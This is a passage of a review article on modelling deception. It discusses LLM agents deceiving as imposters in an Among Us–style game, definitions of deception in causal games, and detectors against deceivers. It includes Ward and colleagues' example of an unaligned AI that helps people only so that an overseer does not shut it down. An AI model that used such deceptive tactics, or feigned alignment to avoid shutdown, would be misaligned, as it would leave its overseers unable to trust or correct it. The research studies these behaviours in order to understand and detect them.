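In the 192 matches, Ahn and colleagues varied the imposters' memory, planning, instructions and reflection after meetings. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times with every pairing of two models and two kinds of crew. Imposters with a long-term plan won 48 of 96 matches, compared with 39 of 96 for those that decided step by step. Reflection after meetings made the same difference. In a one-sided test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 9.6 per cent of the time. That met the 10 per cent threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, but none of the four settings had a significant effect at the usual 5 per cent.

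Changing the crew had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini imposters won 29 of 48 matches against one kind of crew and 12 of 48 against the other. The crews differed in both memory and planning, so it is unclear which mattered. With Qwen3.6-27B, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

To compare models, Ahn and colleagues had each of twelve models play as imposters against every model's crew, including its own, in 1,152 matches. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the best imposter, winning 70.8 per cent of its matches. Good imposters also tended to be good crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. The team then coded the deceptive acts of the three best and three worst imposters in 576 matches.

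The table shows how the number of acts of each kind in a match correlates with an imposter victory. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Kind of act | Examples | In the 192 matches | In the 576 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit and killing | Stalking, checking for witnesses, fleeing | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| Handling bodies and meetings | Ignoring a body, reporting one's own kill | 0.268 | 0.190 |
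| Falsification | False alibi, accusing an innocent player | 0.160 | 0.117 |
| Equivocation | Conceding a small point, "trust me" | 0.041 | −0.123 |
| Camouflage | Faking a task, wandering about | −0.015 | 0.148 |
| Concealment in speech | Hedging, voting against one's own words | −0.043 | −0.027 |

In the 192 matches, the single acts most strongly correlated with winning were killing after checking for witnesses (0.434), fleeing afterwards (0.414) and deliberately not reporting a body (0.270). Among verbal acts, turning a target's own words against them had the strongest correlation (0.210), about the same as stalking (0.208).

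### Whether actions deceive better than words

Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception. Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In a 2023 study they cite, O'Gara found that stronger models deceived better in a text-based game mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion.

The main difficulty is that killing wins the game whether or not it deceives anyone. With six crewmates and two imposters, the imposters win once four crewmates are gone. An imposter can flee from a kill only after killing, and can choose not to report a body only when there is one. The counts for the top three acts therefore partly reflect the number of kills. The coders were told not to count the kill itself, but a match with more kills still has more opportunities for the acts around them. Comparing matches with the same number of kills would be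 a better test.

ARIA also makes every imposter look behind itself for witnesses before it tries to kill. The model judges whether the image contains a witness, but it does not decide to look.

The effect of the talking on the results is also hard to measure. In 35 of the 192 matches there was no meeting at all. The crew won 105 matches, but only seven by voting out both imposters. Either the imposters' lies worked very well or the crews were poor at finding imposters, whatever the imposters said. A lie that prevents an ejection may matter a great deal, but counting lies does not show which ones prevented an ejection.

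Faking tasks is a better test of non-verbal deception, because it does not remove a crewmate. In the 192 matches it had almost no correlation with winning (−0.070). In the model comparison, the three best imposters faked 12.64 tasks per match and the three worst faked 1.91. The correlation with win rate across these six models was 0.72, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level, since a sample of six requires a correlation above about 0.81. Choosing only the best and worst models also tends to exaggerate the correlation.

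The result depends largely on two related Gemini models, which faked 15 to 18 tasks per match. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was the second-best imposter but faked only 3.8, relying more on false accusations and support for its partner. When Ahn and colleagues instead compared the 576 individual matches, the correlation for faking tasks was 0.169, some of which could still reflect other differences between the models.

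Even the versions with minimal instructions included a planning prompt that described faking tasks as a core tactic, so the imposters did not discover this tactic themselves. The results may therefore partly measure how well each model followed that advice.

In another test, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reason for longer before each decision as an imposter. Its win rate fell from 58 to 21 per cent. It kept waiting for a chance to kill without witnesses, and the crew used the time to finish its tasks. The test covered one model in 24 matches, but it shows how more careful concealment can lose the game if it means fewer kills.

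MineAmongUs shows language-model agents combining speech and movement in one deception. In one match, the imposters got an innocent crewmate ejected after their first kill. They then stopped killing for eight steps, faked tasks and kept watching possible victims, while writing in their private plans that another kill might lose them the game. After they killed again, they agreed with each other's alibis and persuaded the crew to eject the player who had reported the body. The plans are better evidence of intention than the actions alone, though the caution about the private plans in Shi and colleagues' work applies here too.

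The weaker models made mistakes that a programmed deceiver like Sarkadi and colleagues' car dealer would not make. One imposter, correcting a player who thought he was dead, said, "I am James, I am the Imposter". Another pair of imposters accused and voted against each other.

### Training agents to deceive less or detect more

Researchers can try to make the speaker more honest or the target harder to fool. Shi and colleagues cite October 2025 work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reduce deceptive dialogue. Training on whole conversations makes sense because a remark that looks harmless by itself can mislead in context, like the guard's half-truth about the truck.

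Ahn and colleagues trained the crew instead, using different examples from earlier matches to train copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. One copy learned from all the crew's decisions in matches the crew had won. Its win rate against imposters run by the larger Qwen3.5-27B rose from 13 to 50 per cent, but it had mainly learned to finish its tasks and still ejected only 19 per cent of the imposters.

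Another copy learned only from votes that correctly named an imposter. It ejected 38 per cent of the same imposters, twice as many as before, but won only 25 per cent of its matches. Each of these figures comes from 16 matches, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

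## Why the models do not combine easily

A robot that could drive and talk, among other agents that remembered what it said, would need something from every strand. Joining the strands is hard because they represent the same things differently. Suppose the guard says "East" and the searcher believes him. A logician records that the searcher's only remaining arrow leads to the world where the supplies are in East. A game theorist records the probability that the searcher assigns to East, perhaps 0.8. A programmer of BDI agents adds the sentence "The supplies are in East" to the searcher's stored beliefs and names the guard as its source. In the public goods game there is nothing to record, because its agents have no beliefs.

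Even the two all-or-nothing versions of belief differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that sentences can express distinctions that sets of possible worlds cannot. Suppose the searcher hears from one person that the supplies are wherever the sergeant sleeps, and from another that the sergeant sleeps at West. A BDI searcher stores two sentences and concludes nothing unless a rule combines them, so the guard can still send it to East. In the possible-worlds logic, the supplies are at West in every world where both sentences are true, so the searcher already believes this. Translating the program into logic therefore removes any deception that relies on the target failing to put two facts together.

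### When "believes" becomes "thinks probable"

To join a logic to a game, a modeller might translate "believes" as "gives a probability above 0.9". Philosophers call this kind of rule the Lockean thesis. Suppose the searcher is 92 per cent sure that the supplies are in East and, independently, 92 per cent sure that East's gate is open. The searcher then believes each claim, but the probability that both are true is $0.92 \times 0.92$, or about 0.85, so the searcher does not believe that both are true. This cannot happen in epistemic logic, because if each claim is true in every world the searcher's arrows reach, both are true in all of those worlds.

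The translation also changes who counts as a liar. Suppose the guard writes an inventory with 28 independent entries and is 92 per cent sure of each. Every entry is sincere, but the probability that they are all right is $0.92^{28}$, or just under 0.1. The guard therefore believes that the whole list is false, and if he wants a reader to believe the list, he is lying by Sakama and colleagues' formula. If the list had only two entries, it would be bullshit. In the original logic, both lists would be sincere, because a message made up of sincere statements is always sincere.

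A higher threshold does not help, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows. Suppose the supplies are in one of eleven depots, all equally likely. The searcher is 91 per cent sure that any particular depot is empty, and so believes this of each depot, but also believes that one of them holds the supplies. No possible world fits these beliefs. The same thing happens with a threshold of 0.99 and 101 depots. Kyburg concluded that a rational person can believe two things without believing both together. Many other philosophers rejected the fixed threshold instead.

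The models also respond differently to new information. Suppose the searcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the supplies are in East, a 12 per cent chance that they are in West, and an 8 per cent chance that someone has taken them away. The searcher therefore believes, with 92 per cent confidence, that they are in one of the two depots. The guard then truthfully says, "East is empty." In the logic, the searcher had considered only East and West possible, and so concludes that the supplies are in West. With probabilities, the chance of West rises only to 60 per cent, and the searcher no longer believes that the supplies are in one of the two depots. A guard who plans with probabilities might use this true remark to make the searcher give up, while one who plans with the logic would expect it to reveal where the supplies are.

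Philosophers have proposed several repairs, each with a drawback. One counts only certainty as belief, which keeps the rules of the logic. But Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1, so nobody could correct the searcher. The searcher should also accept a bet that wins a dollar if the belief is true and loses a million if it is false.

Hannes Leitgeb instead requires that a belief stay probable whatever the believer learns, as long as the new information is compatible with their other beliefs. This restores the rule about believing two things together but allows very few beliefs. With the eleven depots, the searcher cannot even believe that the first one is empty, because learning that nine of the others are empty would reduce the probability of this to one half. If the modeller lists only two possibilities, "the first depot" and "somewhere else", the searcher can believe that the first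 depot is empty. The searcher's beliefs therefore depend on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities.

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly let the searcher rule out any possibility that is much less likely than another. If "much" means more than eight times, the searcher who gives East 80 per cent rules out theft but not West. After hearing that East is empty, this searcher takes theft seriously again, in line with the probabilities. Lin and Kelly proved that no sensible rule can stay in line with probabilities in this way and also guarantee that people simply add compatible information to their beliefs. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory avoids the lottery paradox by grading disbelief in whole numbers instead of probabilities, but it has a less developed account of decisions, which a game needs to weigh payoffs.

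### Intentions and rewards

Sakama and colleagues' formula for a lie includes the guard's intention that the searcher believe something. The depot game has only payoffs for outcomes, and the guard gets his point whether the searcher was misled, guessed badly or went to East because it was nearer. Defining the guard's intention as whatever raises his expected payoff would count some accidental effects as intended. Suppose he sings on his rounds, and searchers who hear him near East assume that he is guarding something there. His singing raises his payoff, so under this definition he intends to mislead them, even if it has never occurred to him that anyone is listening.

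To translate in the other direction, a modeller can reward a program for causing false beliefs, as Aitchison and colleagues did. But in Sarkadi's definition, the false belief serves a further goal. If the reward were large enough, the program would cause false beliefs for their own sake, and might mislead a passer-by who had no interest in the supplies.

Experiments with language-model agents have the same difficulty. Milkowski and Weninger treat deception in Among Us as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes. Researchers can measure these shifts, but a crewmate's honest mistake can cause them too. Milkowski and Weninger also cite reinforcement-learning research in which rewards promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games, so a shared goal does not rule out deception.

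### Statements and movements

The formula for a lie applies to sentences that can be true or false, such as "The supplies are in East", but a robot's step to the right is not a sentence. To apply the formula to the route on which the robot pretends to head for East, a modeller has to decide which sentence the robot communicated and when. If the sentence is "I am going to East", the robot seems to be lying on the way up and to have retracted the statement by the time it reaches West.

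Treating words as evidence, like movements, is easier but ignores whether a remark is true. The modeller needs to know only how much more likely the guard is to make the remark if the supplies are in East than if they are in West. "A truck unloaded at East this morning" and "The supplies are in East" could shift the searcher's belief equally, and nothing in the model would distinguish the half-truth from the lie. Sakama and colleagues' advice to prefer half-truths to lies would make no sense in such a model.

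In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, Dignum and Dignum (2020) describe a similar gap in video games, where BDI agents seemed well suited to playing characters but could not steer their bodies. They argue that BDI reasoning should handle tactics and strategy, and say that the literature does not explain how to connect it to movement.

### Minutes and generations

The guard and the searcher talk for a few minutes, while strategies spread through a population over many rounds of copying. Averaging over conversations is the simplest way to connect the two, but it leaves out differences that determine whether a lie works. Suppose all the searchers in two societies are sceptical, and believe the guard only if their trust in him is at least 0.75. In one society everyone's trust is 0.5, so nobody believes the lie. In the other, half the searchers trust him completely and half do not trust him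 at all, so half believe it. Average trust is 0.5 in both societies, so a population model that stores only the average cannot distinguish them.

Models of a single conversation have the opposite limitation. Sarkadi writes that nobody has explicitly explored how trust and cognitive load change over time between a deceiver and a target, or how the two would revise their models of each other. Sobel's theory of credibility is a partial exception because it covers repeated dealings. More recently, *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) studied language-model agents over many rounds of Avalon, in which they must keep revising their views of other players based on how those players behave.

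### The charge of reductionism

Sarkadi blames these gaps on AI researchers' habit of leaving out real-world factors to keep their models simple and elegant. He argues that deception involves reasoning inside agents, communication between them and the large-scale behaviour that results, at the same time. Someone who models only one of these will miss the phenomenon as a whole, including how the levels affect each other.

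He appeals to the vision researcher David Marr, who argued that the activity of neurons cannot by itself explain what a mind does. The University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* describes Marr's three levels of analysis as questions about what problem a system solves and why, what steps it takes, and how it is physically built. The guard's problem is to keep searchers away from the supplies. His steps might be to simulate what a searcher would conclude from each remark and choose the best remark, and the physical level is his brain or processor. *Blueprints of the Mind* adds that the levels constrain one another and that a theory restricted to one level is incomplete.

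Marr's argument supports joining some strands better than others. A game can specify what the guard should achieve and a BDI program the steps he takes, so the two can describe the same guard at different levels. But a population of guards is a larger system with guards as its parts, not a more abstract description of one guard, and Marr's levels do not explain how to get from a description of one guard to a description of the population. Marr also thought the levels were only loosely related, so researchers can usefully study one at a time.

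Sarkadi's division between interaction and population models draws on Dignum and Dignum, who distinguish multi-agent systems from agent-based models. In multi-agent systems, agents with sophisticated reasoning solve practical problems, whereas in agent-based models many agents follow simple rules so that researchers can understand the behaviour of the whole. Dignum and Dignum say the two research communities work almost independently.

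Their distinction is mainly about purpose, and Sarkadi turns it into one about levels. A model's purpose affects how it should be judged. A simulation that explains why guards lie does not have to be able to guard anything, and a program can guard West well without reasoning as real guards do. Adding the program to the simulation could therefore make the simulation more detailed without improving its explanation. An article in Communications of the ACM nevertheless argues that integration is most needed in modelling social abilities, and notes that researchers in social simulation have advocated it for many years. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Dignum and Dignum make the related argument that current AI agents need explicit models of cognition, cooperation and governance.

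### In defence of narrow models

Sarkadi accepts that reductionism is not bad in itself and that some processes are worth studying in isolation. Narrow models have also produced results that a broader one might not have, such as Sakama and colleagues' proof about lying to oneself and Masters and Sardina's formula for the point where a route reveals its goal. An experiment with people confirmed a prediction of cheap-talk theory about diverging interests. Dignum and Dignum think rational-choice models describe much human behaviour badly, but credit them with producing hypotheses that evidence can refute.

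A model with many adjustable parts can lose this advantage. Suppose searchers may reason to any depth, and those at even depths follow the guard's advice while those at odd depths do the opposite. If 60 per cent of searchers go where he tells them, the model fits by assuming that 60 per cent are at even depths, and it could fit a result of 30 per cent in the same way. No result could refute it unless researchers measured the searchers' depths separately, for example in another game. Adding adjustable levels of trust and skill would give the model even more ways to fit the same result.

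Broad models also require a lot of computation. If each of 100 agents modelled the other 99, and what each of those believed about everyone else, every agent would need $99 + 99^2 = 9{,}900$ models of other minds. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents hold nested models of each other, but uses statistical techniques and approximate solutions to keep the calculations feasible.

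These are good reasons not to put everything into every model. But narrow models sometimes make conflicting predictions about the same act, as when the guard truthfully says that East is empty. Researchers then need a way to compare the predictions, which is the strongest reason to join those models.

### What a joint model would need

In this table, "yes" means a feature is usual in a strand, and "some" means only certain models have it. The last row counts only predictions that researchers have tested on people.

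| A joint model needs | Logic | Games | Dialogue | Robots | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs | Yes | Some | Yes | One level | Some |
| Graded beliefs | Some | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |
| Intention | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Payoffs | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Words and movements as evidence in one belief update | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trust that changes with experience | Some | Some | No | Some | Some |
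| Behaviour that spreads through a population | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Predictions that data can refute | No | Yes | Some | Yes | No |

Some of these entries depend on one or two models. Logic is marked "some" for changing trust because of Trpin and colleagues' coin simulation, and dialogue is marked "some" for payoffs because of Efstathiou and Lemon's trading game. Games are marked "some" for nested beliefs partly because of hypergames, the subject of *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025). The language-model agents in MineAmongUs respond to both speech and movement but have no explicit belief update that a researcher could inspect.

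Bayes' rule could combine evidence from words and movements, but the modeller cannot simply multiply their effects. Suppose 60 per cent of guards are honest, and always name the right depot and walk towards it. The other 40 per cent always name the wrong depot and walk towards that. A searcher who sees a guard walk towards East, or hears him say "East", should be 60 per cent sure that the supplies are there. A searcher who observes both should still be 60 per cent sure, because every guard walks towards the depot he names, so the second observation adds nothing. Treating the two as independent evidence would wrongly raise the figure to 69 per cent. To avoid this error, the searcher needs a model of the plan behind both acts.

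## Formalisms that join some of the strands

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief and intention by what an agent would do if the game were slightly different, in order to bring the logicians' notion of intention into games. A structural causal game is a diagram of what influences what, together with probabilities and payoffs.

### Reading beliefs and intentions from behaviour

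Suppose 80 per cent of guards are honest, so the searcher does well to go wherever the guard says. The other guards want the searcher to fail, but prefer to tell the truth when it makes no difference. The diagram of this game has two chance nodes, for where the supplies are and whether the guard is honest; two decision nodes, for the guard's remark and the searcher's choice of depot; and two utility nodes, for what each player gains.

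Dotted arrows show what an agent observes before deciding. They run from both chance nodes to the guard's remark, and from the remark to the searcher's choice. Solid arrows show the other influences. Both players' gains depend on the location and the searcher's choice, and the guard's gain also depends on his remark and his honesty. No arrow runs from the location to the searcher's choice, because the searcher cannot see into the depots.

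According to Ward and colleagues, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. To apply this test, the modeller adds a dotted arrow that lets the searcher see whether the supplies are in East. Suppose the supplies are in West and a dishonest guard says "East". The searcher goes to East, as it would if it had seen the supplies there. If it had seen that they were not there, it would have gone to West. The searcher therefore believes that the supplies are in East.

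An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been achieved. The dishonest guard intends to influence the searcher's choice, because he would have told the truth if the searcher had been going to East anyway. Deception requires that the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision, that the target believes something false, and that the deceiver does not believe that falsehood. The guard's lie meets all three conditions.

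The robot guard that learned to roll towards East could also meet Ward and colleagues' conditions without representing anyone's beliefs. It would meet them if it would have saved its battery instead of rolling there had the searchers been going to East anyway. Ward and colleagues thus judge a machine by its behaviour, as Park and colleagues do, but still require intention.

This requirement excludes the guard whose singing accidentally misleads searchers, because he would sing even if they were already on their way to East. In one of Ward and colleagues' own examples, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise distorts the signal and a second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine wanted to influence the second's course, but an agent intends only the best outcome it could bring about. Here that outcome is a safe course, so this is not deception either.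 A tennis umpire who makes a mistaken call does not deceive either, because the umpire believes the call.

The guard's true remark about the truck counts as deception. He makes it to send the searcher to East, and the searcher believes that the supplies are there, while the guard does not. Walking towards East would count for the same reasons. But the diagram does not represent what a remark means, so the definition cannot distinguish a half-truth from a lie. Propositions also describe only the variables in the diagram, so the definition cannot express beliefs about beliefs. This rules out the case of the crime boss, who wants an informant to think that the boss believes there are no informants.

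### How little it takes to believe

Under the behavioural test, the payoffs rather than the modeller set the probability threshold for belief, and it can be very low. Suppose the searcher has time to open only one of eleven depots, and gives one of them a 10 per cent chance of holding the supplies and each of the others 9 per cent. The searcher opens the likeliest depot, as someone who knew the supplies were there would. By the definition, the searcher then believes the supplies are there while being 90 per cent sure that they are not.

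The same problem affects an example in the 2022 paper in which Ward and colleagues defined incentives to deceive. In the example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human overseer's preferences or not. An unaligned system prefers not to help people, but values staying on ten times as much as not helping. In one equilibrium it therefore always helps, and the human never shuts it down. The human learns nothing from this behaviour and would do just as well on average by shutting the system down. Yet by the 2023 definition the human believes that the system is aligned, because the human acts as they would if they knew it was aligned.

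The test can also miss a belief. A searcher ordered to open West will do so whatever the guard says, so by this test the searcher cannot believe the guard's lie. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, and that a graded measure of belief might be more precise.

Their 2022 definition was broader because it included omissions and denying someone access to information that the deceiver also lacks. For two players, they proved that a signaller with an incentive to signal a fact also has an incentive to deceive about it exactly when its policy is not truthful. A policy is truthful if it leads the target to act as if it had seen the fact for itself. The later definition is closer to ordinary usage because it requires the target to end up with a false belief.

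### Uncertainty about a mind as well as a world

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process represents what the searcher thinks the guard is thinking. It extends the ordinary partially observable Markov decision process, which models one agent that cannot see the exact state of the world. That agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive version, from 2005, adds uncertainty about a second agent's type, which consists of that agent's goals, senses and beliefs.

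Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, give the rule for updating beliefs in such a model. For a searcher watching a guard, and leaving out the searcher's own actions, it amounts to

$$b'(s',\theta') \propto \sum_{s,\theta} b(s,\theta)\,P(a\mid s,\theta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,P(\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ is the guard's type, $a$ is what the guard did, and a prime marks the situation afterwards. The searcher starts with the old probability of each combination of state and type, $b(s,\theta)$, and multiplies it by the probability that a guard of type $\theta$ would do $a$ in state $s$. The last two factors allow for changes in the world and in the guard's mind.

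The action $a$ can include both a remark and a step, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of guards were honest in both word and movement, and the rest misled with both. If a guard says "East" and walks east, either he is honest and the supplies are in East (prior probability 0.3), or he is dishonest and they are in West (0.2). The searcher should therefore be $0.3/0.5$, or 60 per cent, sure of East.

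The rule can also be used when a guard's words and movements conflict. If some guards lie but walk out of habit to the depot that holds the supplies, a guard who says "East" and walks west reveals that the supplies are in West. But if the searcher has never considered such guards, every combination gets a probability of zero and the rule gives no answer.

The agents in Alon and colleagues' games do not talk to each other. Alon and colleagues mention a 2019 version of the framework, by Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, for agents that communicate. In that version, a target could warn a suspected deceiver before retaliating.

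Each level of nesting greatly increases the computation needed. Suppose the guard's confidence that the supplies are in East can only be a multiple of 10 per cent, so that he has eleven possible beliefs. If he may be friendly or hostile, there are 22 types of guard, and with two possible locations the searcher has 44 combinations to consider. If the searcher's probabilities for these are also multiples of 10 per cent, there are about 19.5 billion ways to assign them. A guard who models the searcher needs a probability for each of these assignments. Alon and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by leaving out uncertainty about the world and sampling possible futures.

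### Passing for someone harmless

In their main experiment, a sender and a receiver play twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. Each round, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver knows of three types of sender, none of which models other minds. One makes random offers. The other two start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, but one wants to keep at least 10 per cent and the other at least 50. The receiver gains by refusing low offers from these two, but refusing a random sender does not affect its later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

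A sender that can model the receiver exploits this by starting with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the sender is random, and then making low offers. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so even a long run of low offers does not change the receiver's belief. On average, these senders kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the senders it considers possible do not include the one it faces. Alon and colleagues argue that the receiver cannot simply add this sender, which reasons at a deeper level, because a model of that sender would have to contain a model of the receiver itself. They therefore give the receiver a way to detect that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

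### Noticing manipulation without understanding it

The receiver makes two checks for each type of sender it knows. First, it tests whether that type would typically produce such a sequence of offers. It simulates many sequences, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and compares the results with the compressed record of the real offers. A record with too many repeated offers compresses too well to be random. Second, the receiver tests whether its total earnings fall within the range it would expect from that type.

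If no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer. This costs the receiver money too, but a sender that can predict the refusals has a reason to avoid triggering them. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the checks work.

The earnings check is easy to apply to the depots. Suppose the searcher knows only honest guards, who are always right, and clueless ones, who guess. A hostile guard pretends to be clueless, and the searcher follows his directions because guessing alone would be no better. Over twelve visits, a clueless guard has about a 2 per cent chance of being right two times or fewer, and about a 7 per cent chance of being right three times or fewer. If the searcher stops listening to any guard whose record is so poor that guessing would do as badly less than 5 per cent of the time, the hostile guard must tell the truth at least three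 times to avoid detection.

A stricter searcher, with a cut-off of 20 per cent, would force him to tell the truth five times but would also wrongly reject about 19 per cent of the guards who really are clueless.

Alon and colleagues found a similar trade-off, with no setting of the checks best against every type of sender. One setting reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. Strict settings also made the receiver refuse senders that really were random, which cost it money.

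The receiver can be worse off even when the ratio is lower. Suppose the sender earns 9.6 and the receiver 2.4 over twelve rounds, a ratio of 4. If the receiver breaks off after four rounds, when the sender has 2.8 and the receiver 1.2, the ratio is 42 per cent lower but the receiver has earned half as much. In the simulations, some settings reduced the receiver's reward by more than half. The checks therefore work better as a deterrent than as a way to recover what the deceiver takes.

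Typical-behaviour checks can also protect a deceiver from an opponent who reasons more deeply. In a second game, based on one by the game theorist Shmuel Zamir, one player may know which of two payoff tables is in force and can mislead an opponent by choosing the row that would suit the other table. An opponent who reasons one step further sees through this and wins 2 points a round from the bluffer. With the check, the bluffer noticed that its opponent was behaving strangely and switched to the row whose worst possible payoff was highest, which was also the honest choice. Both players then scored zero.

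Each player in these simulations expects its opponent to be exactly one level below it. An opponent two levels below can therefore set off the alarm just as a deeper one can, and the receiver may punish an opponent that is merely simpler than expected. Alon and colleagues suggest letting agents consider all lower levels. They also propose that an oversensitive alarm could explain some paranoid thinking in people, but they tested the method only on programs.

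### Deception as interference with a channel

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, leave aside what agents think of each other and ask how information gets from the world to the target. They start from Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a channel can carry:

$$C = W\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $W$ the bandwidth, $S$ the signal strength and $N$ the noise strength. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth carries 4 bits per second. Raising the noise to the signal's strength cuts this to 1 bit. A deceiver can therefore reduce capacity by adding noise, weakening the signal or narrowing the bandwidth. The deceiver can also send a false message or change how the target interprets messages.

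| Type | What the deceiver does | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt degradation | Adds noise | Drives empty trucks past both depots all day | Uncertainty |
| Covert degradation | Hides the signal in the background | Moves the supplies in ordinary bread vans | False belief |
| Denial | Cuts off the channel | Blinds the searcher with a floodlight | Uncertainty |
| Corruption | Replaces a real message with a similar false one | Forges a delivery note for East | False belief |
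| Subversion | Changes how the target processes messages | Convinces the searcher that guarded depots are always empty | False belief |

Kopp and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create or maintain a false belief. Overt degradation and denial do not fit this definition well, because the searcher knows that someone is interfering and may become less certain without believing anything false.

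For corruption, they measure how similar a false message is to a real one, using a formula by Paul Vitányi:

$$\text{similarity}(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{K(XY)-\min(K(X),K(Y))}{\max(K(X),K(Y))}$$

A compression program can approximate $K$, the length of the shortest description of a message. If a real and a forged delivery note each compress to 100 bytes, and the two together to 105, their similarity is 0.95. Compression can thus help a forger as well as the receiver in Alon and colleagues' game. But a note that misspells the quartermaster's name might also score 0.95, even though the searcher could spot the error at once. Kopp and colleagues accept that researchers have to find out by observation how a target judges similarity.

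They report that every known deception they tested fitted one of their four types or a combination of them, counting both kinds of degradation as one type. The half-truth about the truck could be covert degradation, since the guard hides the truck's second trip. But the capacity formula leaves out what messages mean, so it cannot explain why the half-truth works.

Kopp and colleagues then use the effects of deception as inputs to a game. Corruption, for example, can give a player in a hypergame a false view of what the opponent wants. The theory does not determine how much a deception shifts the target's probabilities, so the modeller has to supply that number.

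### Deceivers who change a population and disappear

Their simulation links individual deceptions to a whole population most clearly in this group. Fifty agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In each generation, two new agents replace the two with the lowest scores.

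Agents remember their opponents' last three moves but not who made them. Many use this memory to choose their next move. For example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates if its last opponent did. Deception by degradation replaces the three remembered moves with random ones, and deception by corruption turns every remembered defection into cooperation. Each attempt subtracts a fixed amount from the deceiver's payoff, whether or not the deception helps.

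The payoffs suggest why corruption is the stronger method. A tit-for-tat player that remembers a defection will defect, leaving a defecting opponent with 1 point. After corruption it cooperates, and the opponent gets 5. After degradation it cooperates half the time, and the opponent gets 3 on average. But if the player was already going to cooperate, degradation reduces the opponent's score from 5 to 3. In the simulations, degradation could persist only at costs up to about 0.2, and corruption at costs up to about 0.9.

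When deception had no cost, defectors took over the whole population after about 2,600 generations with degradation and 500 with corruption. At low costs, a few deceivers appeared and then declined, but defectors, most of whom did not deceive, continued to dominate long afterwards. Like the open defectors in the public goods game, these non-deceiving defectors benefited from the damage to cooperation without bearing the cost of deception.

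The anonymous memory helps explain how so few deceivers could do so much damage. A tit-for-tat player with a scrambled memory may defect against an innocent partner, who then defects against someone else. The damage might spread less if players remembered who had cheated them.

Kopp and colleagues found fewer defectors when using degradation lowered deceivers' payoffs more. Ordinary defectors' payoffs are not reduced in this way, so the result supports the claim that deceivers were helping them. It also suggests that making deception less rewarding could protect cooperation, for example by penalising it or teaching people to recognise it.

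The comparison with real-world fake news is weaker. Kopp and colleagues fitted the rise and fall of exploitative agents with epidemic-style equations that other researchers had used for messages on social media. As evidence of a good fit, they report that the estimated group sizes added up to the correct total to four decimal places. But the population size is fixed, and their fitting method preserves a fixed total even when it predicts the individual groups badly. The simulated agents also spread no news, because a deceiver edits its victim's memory.

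### What each formalism supplies

The table applies the checklist for a joint model to the three formalisms. As before, the last row counts only predictions that researchers have tested on people.

| A joint model needs | Structural causal games | Interactive decision processes | Information-theoretic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs | No | Yes, to a fixed depth | No |
| Graded beliefs | No | Yes | No |
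| Intention | Yes, from behaviour | Partly | No |
| Payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words and movements as evidence in one belief update | No | Possible | No |
| Trust that changes with experience | No | Yes, as beliefs about type | Only towards opponents in general |
| Behaviour that spreads through a population | No | No | Yes |
| Predictions that data can refute | No | No | No |

Interactive decision processes capture intention only in part, because the agents in Alon and colleagues' model pursue nothing but reward. Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if an agent following it knowingly creates false beliefs and the policy yields at least as much reward as any alternative. Ward and colleagues' test could fill this gap. A modeller could rerun the ultimatum game with a receiver who already accepts every offer, and see whether the sender still makes a generous first offer.

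Adding a population would be harder. Kopp and colleagues' simulation took 14 days on a fast four-core desktop processor, with agents that remembered three moves and did not model other agents. They report that the time grows with the square of the population, so 100 such agents would need about eight weeks, and reasoning about one another's beliefs would add to that.

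## DAMAS: a proposed layered framework

Causal games, interactive decision processes and information-theoretic simulations each extend one formalism to cover more of deception. Sarkadi instead proposes connecting many different models in one software framework, DAMAS. It is meant for intelligence analysts, who often have to work out after an event whether one party deceived another, and how. In one of their standard methods, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst lists the plausible explanations and compares each with the evidence. This is tedious, and Sarkadi wants software to do much of the routine work.

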